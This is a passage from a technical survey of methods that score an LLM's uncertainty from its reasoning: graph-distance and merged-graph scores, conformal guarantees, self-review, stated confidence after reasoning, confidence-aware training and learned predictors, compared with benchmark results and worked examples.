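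The distance is also a sum, so two long explanations tend to be further apart than two short ones, even if their steps are equally similar. Dividing by the average size of the two graphs would reduce this effect.

### The variance of the distances

Topo-UQ measures uncertainty by the variance of the distances between explanations, not their average, and a higher variance means more uncertainty. If all the explanations are equally far apart, the variance is zero, so the model looks certain even though it has given a different explanation every time.

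Whether the score is exactly zero depends on a detail. Wang and Zhang define the variance over pairs of different explanations. Da and colleagues write it over the full matrix of distances, which also contains a zero for each explanation's distance from itself. The next table compares the two definitions for five explanations, with an invented distance of 0.8 between any two that differ:

| Five explanations | Average distance | Variance over pairs | Variance over full matrix |
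|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four identical, one different | 0.32 | 0.154 | 0.139 |
| Three of one kind, two of another | 0.48 | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| All different | 0.80 | 0 | 0.102 |

If the variance is computed only over distances between pairs of different explanations, five equally different explanations get the same score as five identical ones. The full matrix avoids this because it includes each explanation's zero distance to itself, but five different explanations still look more certain than four identical ones and one different one. The average distance puts the four cases in the expected order. Real distances are never exactly equal, but the variance can still fall as the explanations become more different.

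The variance detects a split between groups of explanations, or an outlier. That can be useful, but a developer who wants to know how much the explanations differ should use the average distance, or at least report it alongside the variance.

### Correlations with faithfulness

Da and colleagues compared Topo-UQ with faithfulness for five models. They expected uncertainty to be high where faithfulness is low, so a negative correlation counts as success. GSM8K contains maths problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of the full R1.

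| Model | Topo-UQ, GSM8K | CoTA, GSM8K | Topo-UQ, BoolQ | CoTA, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.35 | −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.43 | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.14 | −0.04 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Da and colleagues' method has the most negative correlation in only six of the ten cases, though they say it consistently outperforms the baselines. On GSM8K, CoTA did better for the distilled R1 and Phi-4. Phi-4 and Llama-3-8B were the worst at producing usable graphs, so the method suits models that are good at following complicated instructions.

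Even the strongest correlation, −0.43, leaves most of the variation in faithfulness unexplained. Da and colleagues used samples of 20 questions, and a correlation from a single sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.2. They averaged over 1,000 resamples, which makes the estimate more stable but adds no new questions.

It is also unclear which deletion cost produced these numbers. The first version of the paper based the cost only on a node's similarity to the rest of its own graph. The final version added the comparison with the other graph, yet nine of the ten Topo-UQ correlations are the same to two decimal places. The tenth, for Llama-3.3-70B on BoolQ, changed from −0.14 to −0.24.

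The largest correlations in the comparison have the wrong sign. For the distilled R1, faithfulness had a correlation of +0.56 with the variance of embedding distances on BoolQ and +0.68 with the variance of entailment distances on GSM8K. These scores contain a good deal of information about faithfulness, but a developer who used them as intended would trust the less faithful explanations. Both baselines also use the variance, so their failure doesn't show that embedding or entailment distances are useless.

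CoTA's sign is also puzzling. CoTA is high when explanations agree, so it has to be reversed to serve as an uncertainty score, but the definition in the first version of Da and colleagues' paper doesn't include a reversal. If they used CoTA as defined, −0.40 would mean that the distilled R1's explanations were less faithful when they agreed more.

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, found such a pattern with a score of their own. They drew 20 explanations per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 and the distilled R1, on five datasets, and had GPT-4o break each one into a graph of simple facts. Their distance adjusts for graph size and gives a weight of 40% to the similarity of the conclusions, so it doesn't ignore the answer completely. The score is the Graph Reasoning Coherence Score, or GRCS:

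GRCS = 1 / (1 + average distance)

GRCS is higher when explanations are more alike: identical explanations score 1, and explanations with an average distance of 0.8 score 0.56. GRCS correlated negatively with faithfulness in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, which Revalor and colleagues count as a success for an uncertainty measure. But by the formula for GRCS, this means explanations were less faithful the more they agreed, the opposite of what Tanneru and colleagues reported.

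Revalor and colleagues point to mode collapse, in which a model keeps repeating the same flawed shortcut. Easy questions could produce the same pattern. On an easy question, a model tends to give the same explanation each time. It can also answer correctly before reading most of the explanation, so the early-answering test gives a low faithfulness score. Agreement between explanations would then occur with both low faithfulness and correct answers. A developer could test this hypothesis by comparing explanations of similarly difficult questions.

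Topo-UQ had mixed results in the same experiments. Its correlations were negative for Llama 3.1 8B and the distilled R1 on GSM8K and BoolQ, reaching about −0.30. They were positive or close to zero for Phi-4 on all five datasets, and positive for Llama on the three harder datasets. A developer therefore can't assume even the sign of the correlation for a new model or subject.

Revalor and colleagues also measured accuracy when they took the answer from the most typical of the 20 explanations instead of the most common answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on GSM8K and by 9.0 on a set of medical exam questions. For the distilled R1, accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They argue that the lost answers were often lucky guesses with unsound reasoning. That may be a good reason to reject an explanation,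 but a lucky guess should still count as correct when a score is meant to predict correct answers.

Da and colleagues acknowledge that they validated Topo-UQ against faithfulness without considering whether the answers were right. Neither their correlations nor those of Revalor and colleagues are evidence that a score predicts correctness.

### Merging the explanations into one graph

Zhang and colleagues, whose path-counting score appeared in the previous section, do test against correctness. They score each answer within a single merged graph instead of measuring distances between separate graphs. This takes the final answer into account again, but similarity between steps still affects the score.

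The merged graph links equivalent steps from different explanations. The links run in both directions, and explanations with the same answer end at the same node.

Suppose that three explanations of the train journey all start with 20 minutes from 9:40 to 10:00. Two of them add 75 minutes and get 95. The third reads the 1:15 between 10:00 and 11:15 as 115 minutes and gets 135. There are links between all three first steps and between the two steps that give 75 minutes. The three scores use this graph in different ways:

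- CenConf uses Katz centrality, which gives a node credit for each node that leads to it, and less credit for nodes further back. Each answer's confidence is its share of the total centrality of all the answers.
- PathConv is the path count from the previous section.
- PathWeight merges equivalent steps into one node, with a weight equal to the number of steps merged. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths to each answer.

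| Score | For 95 minutes | For 135 minutes | Confidence in 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0.67 |
| CenConf | Centrality 1.25 | Centrality 1.11 | 0.53 |
| PathConv | 20 paths | 5 paths | 0.80 |
| PathWeight | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.67 |

The CenConf figures use Zhang and colleagues' default setting, which divides the credit by ten at each step back. Every node also starts with the same basic centrality, which keeps the two answers close to even. PathConv exaggerates the majority because each link creates several new paths.

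PathWeight depends on how finely the explanations are divided into steps. If the two correct explanations split their 75 minutes into 60 and 15, with both steps shared, the weights become 3 × 2 × 2, or 12, and the confidence in 95 rises from 0.67 to 0.80 even though the reasoning hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to use the smallest possible steps, so a developer who changes that instruction should recalibrate the score.

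Their experiments used two small open models, ten sampled explanations per question, and three datasets: competition maths (MATH500), science and engineering questions (MMLU-Pro), and formal logic (FOLIO). The AUROC results were:

| Score | Gemma: maths | Gemma: science | Gemma: logic | Llama: maths | Llama: science | Llama: logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 0.753 | 0.698 | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.731 | 0.800 |
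| CenConf | 0.767 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| PathConv | 0.809 | 0.785 | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| PathWeight | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.829 | 0.840 | 0.820 | 0.855 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight an improvement from 0.609 to 0.815 for Gemma on maths, where 0.609 is the result for P(True). PathWeight beats answer agreement, a stronger baseline, by between 0.047 and 0.110. This gain is smaller but still consistent, and it is better evidence that comparing steps helps predict correctness than any of the faithfulness studies provide.

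CenConf's advantage is more fragile. Zhang and colleagues tried four settings for the credit passed back, using Llama on the maths problems from the main results. The default of 0.1 gave an AUROC of 0.830. At 0.01 and 0.5, AUROC fell to 0.795 and 0.789, about the same as answer agreement. Other definitions of centrality gave much lower AUROCs, between 0.643 and 0.692.

The graph can make up for having fewer samples. On the maths problems, PathWeight with three explanations from Llama had an AUROC of 0.791, close to the 0.793 that answer agreement reached with ten. But building the graph takes extra calls to find equivalent steps. Ten explanations of five or six steps form 45 pairs and need about 250 short checks, while three explanations need about 16. Loops, mainly caused by mistakes in these checks, appeared in fewer than 5% of graphs, and Zhang and colleagues removed them by deleting links.

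A system can use a score like this to decide which questions to send to a stronger model. When Zhang and colleagues sent the 15% of maths questions with the lowest PathWeight scores to a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.6%. Sending every question raised it to 58.1%. They didn't try selecting questions by answer agreement, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on the graph.

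All three scores share a weakness with answer agreement. Each divides an answer's support by the total for all the answers in the graph, so if every explanation reaches the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 1, however much the explanations differ. The merged graph therefore can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest skipping the graph when the answers are unanimous, to save computation. A score that leaves out the answer, such as CoTA or an average distance, could still vary across questions with unanimous answers, but the published correlations don't show whether it would identify which of those answers are wrong.

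### Complexity and preference

*GUT* (2026) also compares samples, but it scores uncertainty by the complexity of a graph of the possible branches at each reasoning step, rather than by similarity. It reports an average AUROC 13.33% higher than the best competing methods. It also trains the model by rewarding low uncertainty, which reduced the uncertainty score by 13.95% on average and raised accuracy by 1.93%. Anyone who trains a model this way should then retest the score, because the model could learn to write simpler, more uniform explanations without becoming much more accurate.

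*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* has the language model choose between pairs of its own solutions. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each solution a strength *s* and sets the probability that solution *i* beats solution *j* at sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). Uncertainty is high if the ranking changes between trials or if several solutions are about equally strong within a trial. Two very different explanations would not lower confidence if the language model consistently chose the same one. This avoids CoTA's problem with alternative sound methods, but a language model could also consistently choose a bad explanation. Across five models and eight benchmarks, the paper found that these choices add information that the spread of the answers doesn't contain.

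### Statistical guarantees for explanations

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Li and Huai (2025) provide one using conformal prediction, a family of methods that uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that the average error on new examples stays below a chosen limit. They define an explanation as the set of words in the question that matter for the answer.

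The labelled examples are questions in which people have marked the essential words. The model gives every word an importance score between 0 and 1, and the method keeps the words that score at least 1 − λ. The loss for a question is the share of marked words that the method misses, so if people marked four words and the method keeps three of them, the loss is 0.25. With *n* labelled questions and a chosen limit α, the method uses the smallest λ for which

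average loss ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

Raising λ keeps more words, so the loss never increases. The method guarantees that the expected loss on a new question is at most α, which means it keeps at least a share 1 − α of the marked words on average, or 55% when α is 0.45. It could meet this guarantee by keeping every marked word in half the questions and only a tenth of the marked words in the other half.

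The guarantee holds even if the model's importance scores are worthless, because the method can compensate by keeping more words. Better scores produce shorter lists. On a set of medical exam questions with the limit α set to 0.45, Gemini 2.0 Flash's lists averaged 2.99 words per question. Li and Huai tested limits of 0.45 and 0.8, and the second allows the method to miss 80% of the marked words. Stricter limits would be more useful in medicine but would require longer lists.

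The new questions also have to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Typing errors or unusual wording can break this condition, so Li and Huai add a version that allows for a limited number of replaced words. It considers synonyms for each word and uses the word's highest importance score across all versions of the question. This restores the guarantee for those replacements but makes the lists slightly longer.

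The guarantee covers only which words people consider important. The explanation could still be unfaithful if the model didn't use those words, and the answer could still be wrong. A guarantee about correctness would need labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

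## Scoring an explanation by reviewing its content

A model can also score confidence in an answer by reading the explanation and judging whether it supports the answer. The reviewer can be the model that wrote the explanation or a separate model. It can make a reasonable guess about whether the answer is correct from the question and answer alone, because models make more mistakes on hard questions. A fair test of the explanation's value therefore compares the reviewer's scores with and without the explanation.

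### Arguing for every candidate answer

Language models tend to give high confidence to their own answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, reasoned that good evidence for another answer should lower that confidence. They first tested the idea on pairs of texts in which people had made a small edit that changed the right answer. For example, if an editor changes "a delight throughout" to "a bore throughout" in a film review, a model that labels both versions positive must be wrong about one of them.

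Let c₁ be the model's confidence in its answer for the original text, c₂ its confidence in its answer for the edited text, and *k* the number of possible answers. The adjusted score is

½ (c₁ + c₂) if the two answers differ

½ (c₁ + (1 − c₂) / (k − 1)) if they are the same

If the model calls both reviews positive with a confidence of 0.9, the first answer's score drops to 0.50. With GPT-3.5, this adjustment gave a higher AUROC than answer agreement or stated confidence, but someone has to write an edited version of every question.

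"Think Twice" uses written justifications instead of edited questions:

1. For each candidate answer, the model writes a justification of why it could be correct.
2. A new prompt shows the question with all the justifications and asks for the most likely answers, with a probability for each.
3. The program repeats step 2 with the justifications in different orders and averages the probabilities for the answer it is scoring.

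Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on six datasets, which cover the sentiment of reviews, inference between sentences, and common sense. They also tried other material in the final prompt. The average AUROC over the six datasets was:

| Explanations in the final prompt | Averaging | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.709 |
| None | Over several prompts | 0.786 |
| Ordinary chains of thought | Over several orders | 0.716 |
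| One justification per answer | None | 0.738 |
| One justification per answer | Over several orders | 0.807 |

Justifications for every answer worked much better than the same number of ordinary chains of thought. This supports the coverage argument, because ordinary chains of thought may all justify the same answer.

However, averaging accounts for much of the improvement. Without it, the justifications raised AUROC by only 0.029 over a prompt with no explanations. When both methods used averaging, the advantage was 0.021, and the method without explanations did better on two of the six datasets. Averaging over prompts isn't quite the same as averaging over orders, but the comparison suggests that the justifications add little.

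The benefit also depends on which answer the developer wants to score. Li and colleagues mainly scored the answer GPT-3.5 gave at a temperature of 0. When they instead scored the most common answer among samples that reasoned first, AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.835 to 0.750, close to answer agreement's 0.743. Like Becker and Soatto's weighted average, the method succeeds partly by lowering confidence in quick answers that would change after reasoning.

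With a second model, GLM-4, "Think Twice" beat answer agreement on product reviews (0.833 against 0.734) and sentence inference (0.820 against 0.664) but did worse on CommonsenseQA (0.725 against 0.831). More recent evidence is encouraging for the general approach. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four models and found that methods which use the list of possible answers had a clear advantage on multiple-choice questions.

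### Rereading the reasoning for flaws

Another approach is to have the model review the reasoning behind its answer. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this introspective uncertainty quantification in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. The model first answers a question and states its confidence. A new session of the same model then receives the question, the reasoning and the answer, and states its own confidence in that answer. The new session isn't asked for a new answer, so that it focuses on the reasoning it was given.

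Mei and colleagues used three prompts for the second session:

- **Low** asks the model to think about the reasoning and state its confidence.
- **Medium** asks it to identify the flaws in the reasoning first.
- **High** also asks for the flaws, but hides the confidence from the first session.

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), questions with implicit reasoning steps (StrategyQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA). Averaged over the models, Low slightly increased expected calibration error. Medium reduced it on all three datasets, and High reduced it on GPQA and SimpleQA but not on StrategyQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved most on SimpleQA, the hardest set. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its confidence figures between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled.

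These results don't show that the second session found real flaws. Suppose a model is right on 40% of questions and always states 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0.50. If a critical prompt makes it always state 60% instead, ECE falls to 0.20, but AUROC stays at 0.5. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their improvements could come partly from lower confidence on all answers, right or wrong. They also didn't test a second session that saw only the answer, which would have shown whether the reasoning mattered.

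Newer models do poorly at rating their own responses when they aren't asked to look for flaws. Hayes and colleagues showed three models a question and their own response, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC was 0.645 for GPT-5-mini, 0.637 for GPT-5.2 and 0.569 for Qwen3.5.

### Confidence stated after long reasoning

Reasoning models can consider alternatives and check their work before they state their confidence, so the review becomes part of the explanation. Three studies from 2025 tested whether this review makes the stated confidence more reliable.

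Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek R1 reasoned. They cut the reasoning off at a token limit and added the word "Wait" if the model stopped early. On 270 questions about facts and maths, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of it. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

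Better answers can't explain all of this improvement. On the factual questions, 200 tokens of reasoning raised accuracy only from 51% to 53% but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy over ten short answers used about the same number of tokens in total and reached 0.89. On maths, AUROC was 0.73 for stated confidence after 200 tokens and 0.86 for semantic entropy. But these two figures were computed on different answers, and accuracy on maths was only 25% for the short answers, compared with 56% after reasoning.

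*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. Sometimes most of the gain was in calibration. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the distilled R1 had a much lower ECE than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.042 vs. 0.129) but only a slightly higher AUROC (0.782 vs. 0.769).

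Yoon and colleagues removed parts of the reasoning one at a time and had the distilled R1 model answer again, to find out which parts helped. They used GPT-4.1 to remove hedges and, in a separate edit, alternatives and backtracking. NonambigQA is another set of factual questions.

| Reasoning shown to the model | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, NonambigQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
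| None | 0.689 | 0.618 | 0.150 | 0.359 |
| Complete | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 0.763 | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without hedges | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.161 | 0.341 |

The first two rows compare stated confidence with and without an explanation. The explanation raised AUROC by 0.093 and 0.131, although accuracy also rose by about three percentage points on each dataset. Discussing confidence directly contributed little. Removing alternatives and backtracking worsened the results more, especially calibration. This fits the coverage argument that a model has more to base its confidence on when it has written down a rival answer and rejected it.

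Models without special training in reasoning can also benefit. Yoon and colleagues gave GLM-4 three examples of long reasoning to imitate. On TriviaQA, its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning could increase overconfidence, which seems to contradict these results. They ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely improved and ECE increased. For questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort, accuracy is zero, so ECE is the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

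Differences in what the studies compared help reconcile their results. Podolak and Verma saw the largest gain when they went from no reasoning to a few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues compared different amounts of reasoning in models that were already reasoning, and their last test leaves out every mistake that extra reasoning corrected. Yoon and colleagues also found that making a model continue reasoning after it had finished didn't reliably improve calibration. A developer should therefore let a model reason before it states its confidence, but shouldn't expect calibration to keep improving with more reasoning.

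All three studies found that reasoning models seldom state low confidence. The distilled R1 rarely went below 55% in Yoon and colleagues' tests, and Mei and colleagues found that most stated confidences were above 85%. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* found that stated confidence ranked answers better than agreement did. However, GPT-5.6-sol almost always stated about 98%, so newer models can still have the problem of seldom stating low confidence.

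### Hedges and key words

Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" increased AUROC, which is surprising because they seem like useful signs of doubt. After the edit, the model nearly always gave a confidence of either 95% or 65% on TriviaQA. Answers at 95% were usually right and those at 65% usually wrong, so the ranking improved even though the figures were too high overall. The hedges had helped keep the figures realistic, but the information that separated right from wrong answers was elsewhere in the reasoning.

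A developer can also turn hedges directly into a score. Wang and Zhang describe three ways: assign each phrase a value from human judgements, learn the values from labelled examples, or have a language model interpret the phrase in context. The first two rely on a phrase keeping roughly the same meaning across tasks, but Liu and Cohan found that it often didn't. Across 11 datasets, the average confidence behind a hedge tended to rise and fall with the model's accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.47 for ten of the 13 models and 0.63 for GPT-5. A value learned on easy questions would therefore tend to be too high for hard ones.

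Hedges also cover a narrow range of confidence. Within a dataset, different phrases had similar average confidence, even though confidence in individual sentences usually ran from 0 to 1. Within that narrow range, larger models' phrases formed several distinct groups, while smaller models' phrases tended to form one main group. At best, hedges may distinguish a few coarse levels of confidence. Liu and Cohan estimated confidence from agreement between samples, so their study doesn't show how well hedges predict correctness.

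*CoT-UQ* (2025) looks for evidence of doubt in the important words instead. The model picks out key words from each step of its reasoning and rates how much each one matters to the answer. One version of the score then averages the token probabilities of these words, using the ratings as weights. For the train journey, suppose the key words are "20", "75" and "95", with ratings of 8, 9 and 10 and probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.97. These figures are invented. The score is

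(8 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.97) / 27 = 0.84

The probability of the final answer alone is 0.97, because the model is nearly certain of the sum once it has written 20 and 75. The explanation adds information here because the model was uncertain about the 75. But the method needs token probabilities, and it can't detect a mistake that the model writes with high probability at every step.

### Training a model to report its confidence

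Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* after its reasoning, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

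Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.9, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.27. If it states 0.6, its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.36, the highest possible for this answer. In general, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*².

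Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The Brier score alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, whereas an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.24.

Damani and colleagues report that this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse. But the reward depends only on the answer and the confidence figure, so the model has no direct incentive to give sound reasons for its doubt.

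*SaySelf* (2024) also trains the model to explain its doubt. For each training question, it samples several lines of reasoning and groups them by answer, and a stronger model summarises where they disagree. In the hotel example, the disagreement might be over whether to count the last day. The model being trained then learns to give an answer, a summary of this kind and a confidence figure in a single response. Reinforcement learning also penalises confident mistakes.

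This method samples during training instead of during use, and readers can see from the response what the model is unsure about. The explanation contributes less to the confidence score, because the scores used in initial training are based on how often the samples agree. A model trained on agreement can learn to assign high confidence to mistakes it makes consistently, unless the later reinforcement learning corrects this.

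### A separate model as the reader

Podolak and Verma also tested whether another model could recover the distilled R1's confidence from its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning, listed the answers mentioned there, and predicted which one R1 would give. The entropy of this prediction was the uncertainty score. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, the score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for R1's own stated confidence.

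The evidence is too weak to establish Podolak and Verma's conclusion that R1 has no hidden sense of its uncertainty and has to write out alternatives to estimate it. The two scores were equally good overall, but their correlation was only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. The result does show that a developer can get a useful score from the reasoning, when it is available, without asking the original model for one.

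Hayes and colleagues trained the main version of their predictor, Pinocchio, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that takes text and images as input. The training set has 32,419 labelled responses to questions from 20 benchmarks. They favoured benchmarks where strong models are right 20–80% of the time, so that the training data would include plenty of mistakes. Pinocchio takes as input the question and up to 800 characters of each response. A version with 0.8 billion parameters worked about as well.

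The predictor's AUROC of 0.863 compares with 0.649 for a combination of stated confidence and response length. Hayes and colleagues also changed what it could read:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question, 800 characters of the response, names of the model and benchmark | 0.863 |
| Without the model's name | 0.850 |
| Without either name | 0.813 |
| Without the question | 0.805 |
| Only 400 characters of the response | 0.836 |
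| Only 200 characters of the response | 0.790 |
| Up to 1,600 characters of the response | 0.869 |

Longer responses helped, which suggests that the predictor uses some of the explanation. But cutting a response at 200 characters can also remove the final answer, and Hayes and colleagues didn't test the final answer alone, so we don't know how much of the AUROC depends on the explanation.

Some of the predictor's performance comes from recognising difficult material. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 88% across the benchmarks, so a predictor given only the benchmark's name could rank many responses correctly. Within individual benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.793, ranging from 0.557 to 0.958. On the 397 questions that some models answered correctly and others did not, the average AUROC within each question was 0.726, which is the best measure of how well the predictor evaluates a response.

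The predictor also works on models that weren't in its training set. Its average AUROC across 13 such models from eight organisations was 0.814, with 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This performance depended on having weaker models in the training set. On 11 unseen models, a predictor trained on only the four strongest models averaged 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised this to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814.

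Calibration carried over less well than ranking. On four unseen open models, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.259, but recalibrating the scores on 100 labelled examples per model reduced it to 0.076.

For three models, Hayes and colleagues estimated that a system could automatically accept between 27% and 35% of responses while keeping at least 90% of the accepted ones correct. Of the 1,953 test responses, 48 were wrong despite scoring above 0.9, and many of these described an image plausibly but incorrectly. The predictor was also weak on the hardest questions, where correct responses contain many of the same qualifications as wrong ones.

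Pinocchio doesn't help locate errors. When Hayes and colleagues used it to judge individual reasoning steps, its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. A developer can use its score to decide which responses need review, but the reviewer still has to find the faulty step.

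## Do explanation scores predict correctness better?

Most results so far come from researchers who proposed a score and chose its baselines. Two benchmarks from June 2026 ran the same tests on many existing scores without proposing a new one. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, and Ou and colleagues compared 21, including several based on token probabilities. In both, most explanation-based scores ranked answers no better than scores that ignore the explanation, and often worse; the one clear success was on multiple-choice questions.

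### What a fair comparison needs

Every method should score the same answers, because a method that chooses its own answers can raise its AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot. Suppose a model gets 78 of 100 questions right, and a score ranks a right answer above one of the 22 wrong ones 70% of the time, for an AUROC of 0.70. A new method then turns 12 of the right answers into wrong ones, and its score ranks the remaining right answers above these new mistakes 95% of the time. If nothing else changes, AUROC rises to (22 × 0.70 + 12 × 0.95) / 34, or 0.79, although the model now answers only 66 questions correctly.

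The methods should also use similar amounts of computation, counting every call. Wang and Zhang compute CoTA by generating an original response and five samples, then rewriting each of the six as a list of steps, which takes twelve calls before any entailment checks. The fair baseline pools stated percentages over the same number of calls.

Researchers who rescale entropies or graph distances to measure calibration should fit the rescaling on questions outside the test set. Otherwise even a useless score can look perfectly calibrated. For example, replacing every score with the accuracy on the test set reduces expected calibration error to zero. The set used for fitting also has to be large enough. An accuracy estimated from 50 answers has a standard error of up to 0.07, so small differences in calibration error after such a fit are unreliable.

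A comparison should also report error bars and include the token-count baseline that Agnimo and colleagues use. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.02 when roughly half the answers are right, and about 0.04 when only 22 are wrong. The best way to compare two scores for the same answers is to resample the questions many times and calculate the difference in AUROC each time, because a hard sample tends to affect both scores.

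Neither benchmark meets all these conditions. Wang and Zhang drew five samples for each method that needs them and set aside separate questions for rescaling, but they report no error bars. They also have no token-probability baseline because they tested only methods that work from text. Ou and colleagues include token probabilities and error margins, but they tested explanation-based scores only on very small models. Neither team reports a length baseline.

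### Results from 24 text-only methods

Wang and Zhang tested two small open models (Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They took 500 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine several facts, and CoQA questions are asked in the course of a conversation. GPT-5.1 judged whether the open-ended answers were correct.

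By default, the models reasoned before answering, whatever the method. The benchmark therefore tests whether it helps to examine an explanation once the model has written it. It doesn't test whether writing one helps. The average AUROC results were:

| Score | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge in one response, converted to a number | 0.698 | 0.746 |
| Stated percentage, one response | 0.722 | 0.758 |
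| Probabilities for two candidates, one response | 0.746 | 0.800 |
| Probabilities that sum to 1, one response | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| The four scores above, each pooled over five responses | 0.790–0.825 | 0.781–0.848 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| Ten other ways of comparing sampled answers | 0.756–0.783 | Not tested |
| CoTA | 0.698 | 0.502 |
| PathWeight | 0.760 | 0.629 |
| ArgLLMs | 0.721 | 0.772 |
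| "Think Twice" | Not tested | 0.858 |
| UF Calibration | Not tested | 0.856 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | Not tested |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |

Each open-ended figure is an average over 12 combinations of model and dataset, so its standard error is probably about 0.01. This makes differences among the answer-comparison methods hard to interpret, but CoTA's result is clearly lower. CoTA ranked answers no better than a single hedge and was badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.283, compared with 0.086 for pooled probabilities that sum to 1.

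Wang and Zhang suggest that CoTA's step matching is too strict, the problem that the train example showed.

PathWeight avoids part of the problem by adding up the support for each answer in a merged graph. On open-ended questions, it did almost exactly as well as semantic entropy, which needs no graph. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage over answer agreement, but they used ten explanations per question instead of five, and their questions were about maths, science and logic. Explanations of a factual answer may contain few intermediate steps worth matching. Wang and Zhang's extractor also divides the reasoning into steps differently from the original method, and PathWeight is sensitive to that division.

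The results for GPT-5-mini are even less favourable. Its average AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.708 for PathWeight, which uses five samples and a graph, and between 0.717 and 0.769 for the 11 methods that compare answers. A single prompt that asked the model to report probabilities summing to 1 did better, at 0.817.

ArgLLMs is closer to a review of content. The model writes arguments for and against its answer, then arguments for and against those, and states a confidence in each. The program works up from the bottom of this tree. At each point it combines the strengths *s* of the supporting arguments, and separately those of the attacking arguments, as

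1 − Π(1 − s)

It then subtracts the attack from the support. If the difference *d* is positive, an argument with stated confidence *c* gets the strength *c* + *d*(1 − *c*). Otherwise it gets *c* + *dc*. For example, an answer might have a stated confidence of 0.7, one supporting argument of strength 0.6 and one attacking argument of strength 0.8. Then *d* is −0.2, and the answer's final score is 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.56.

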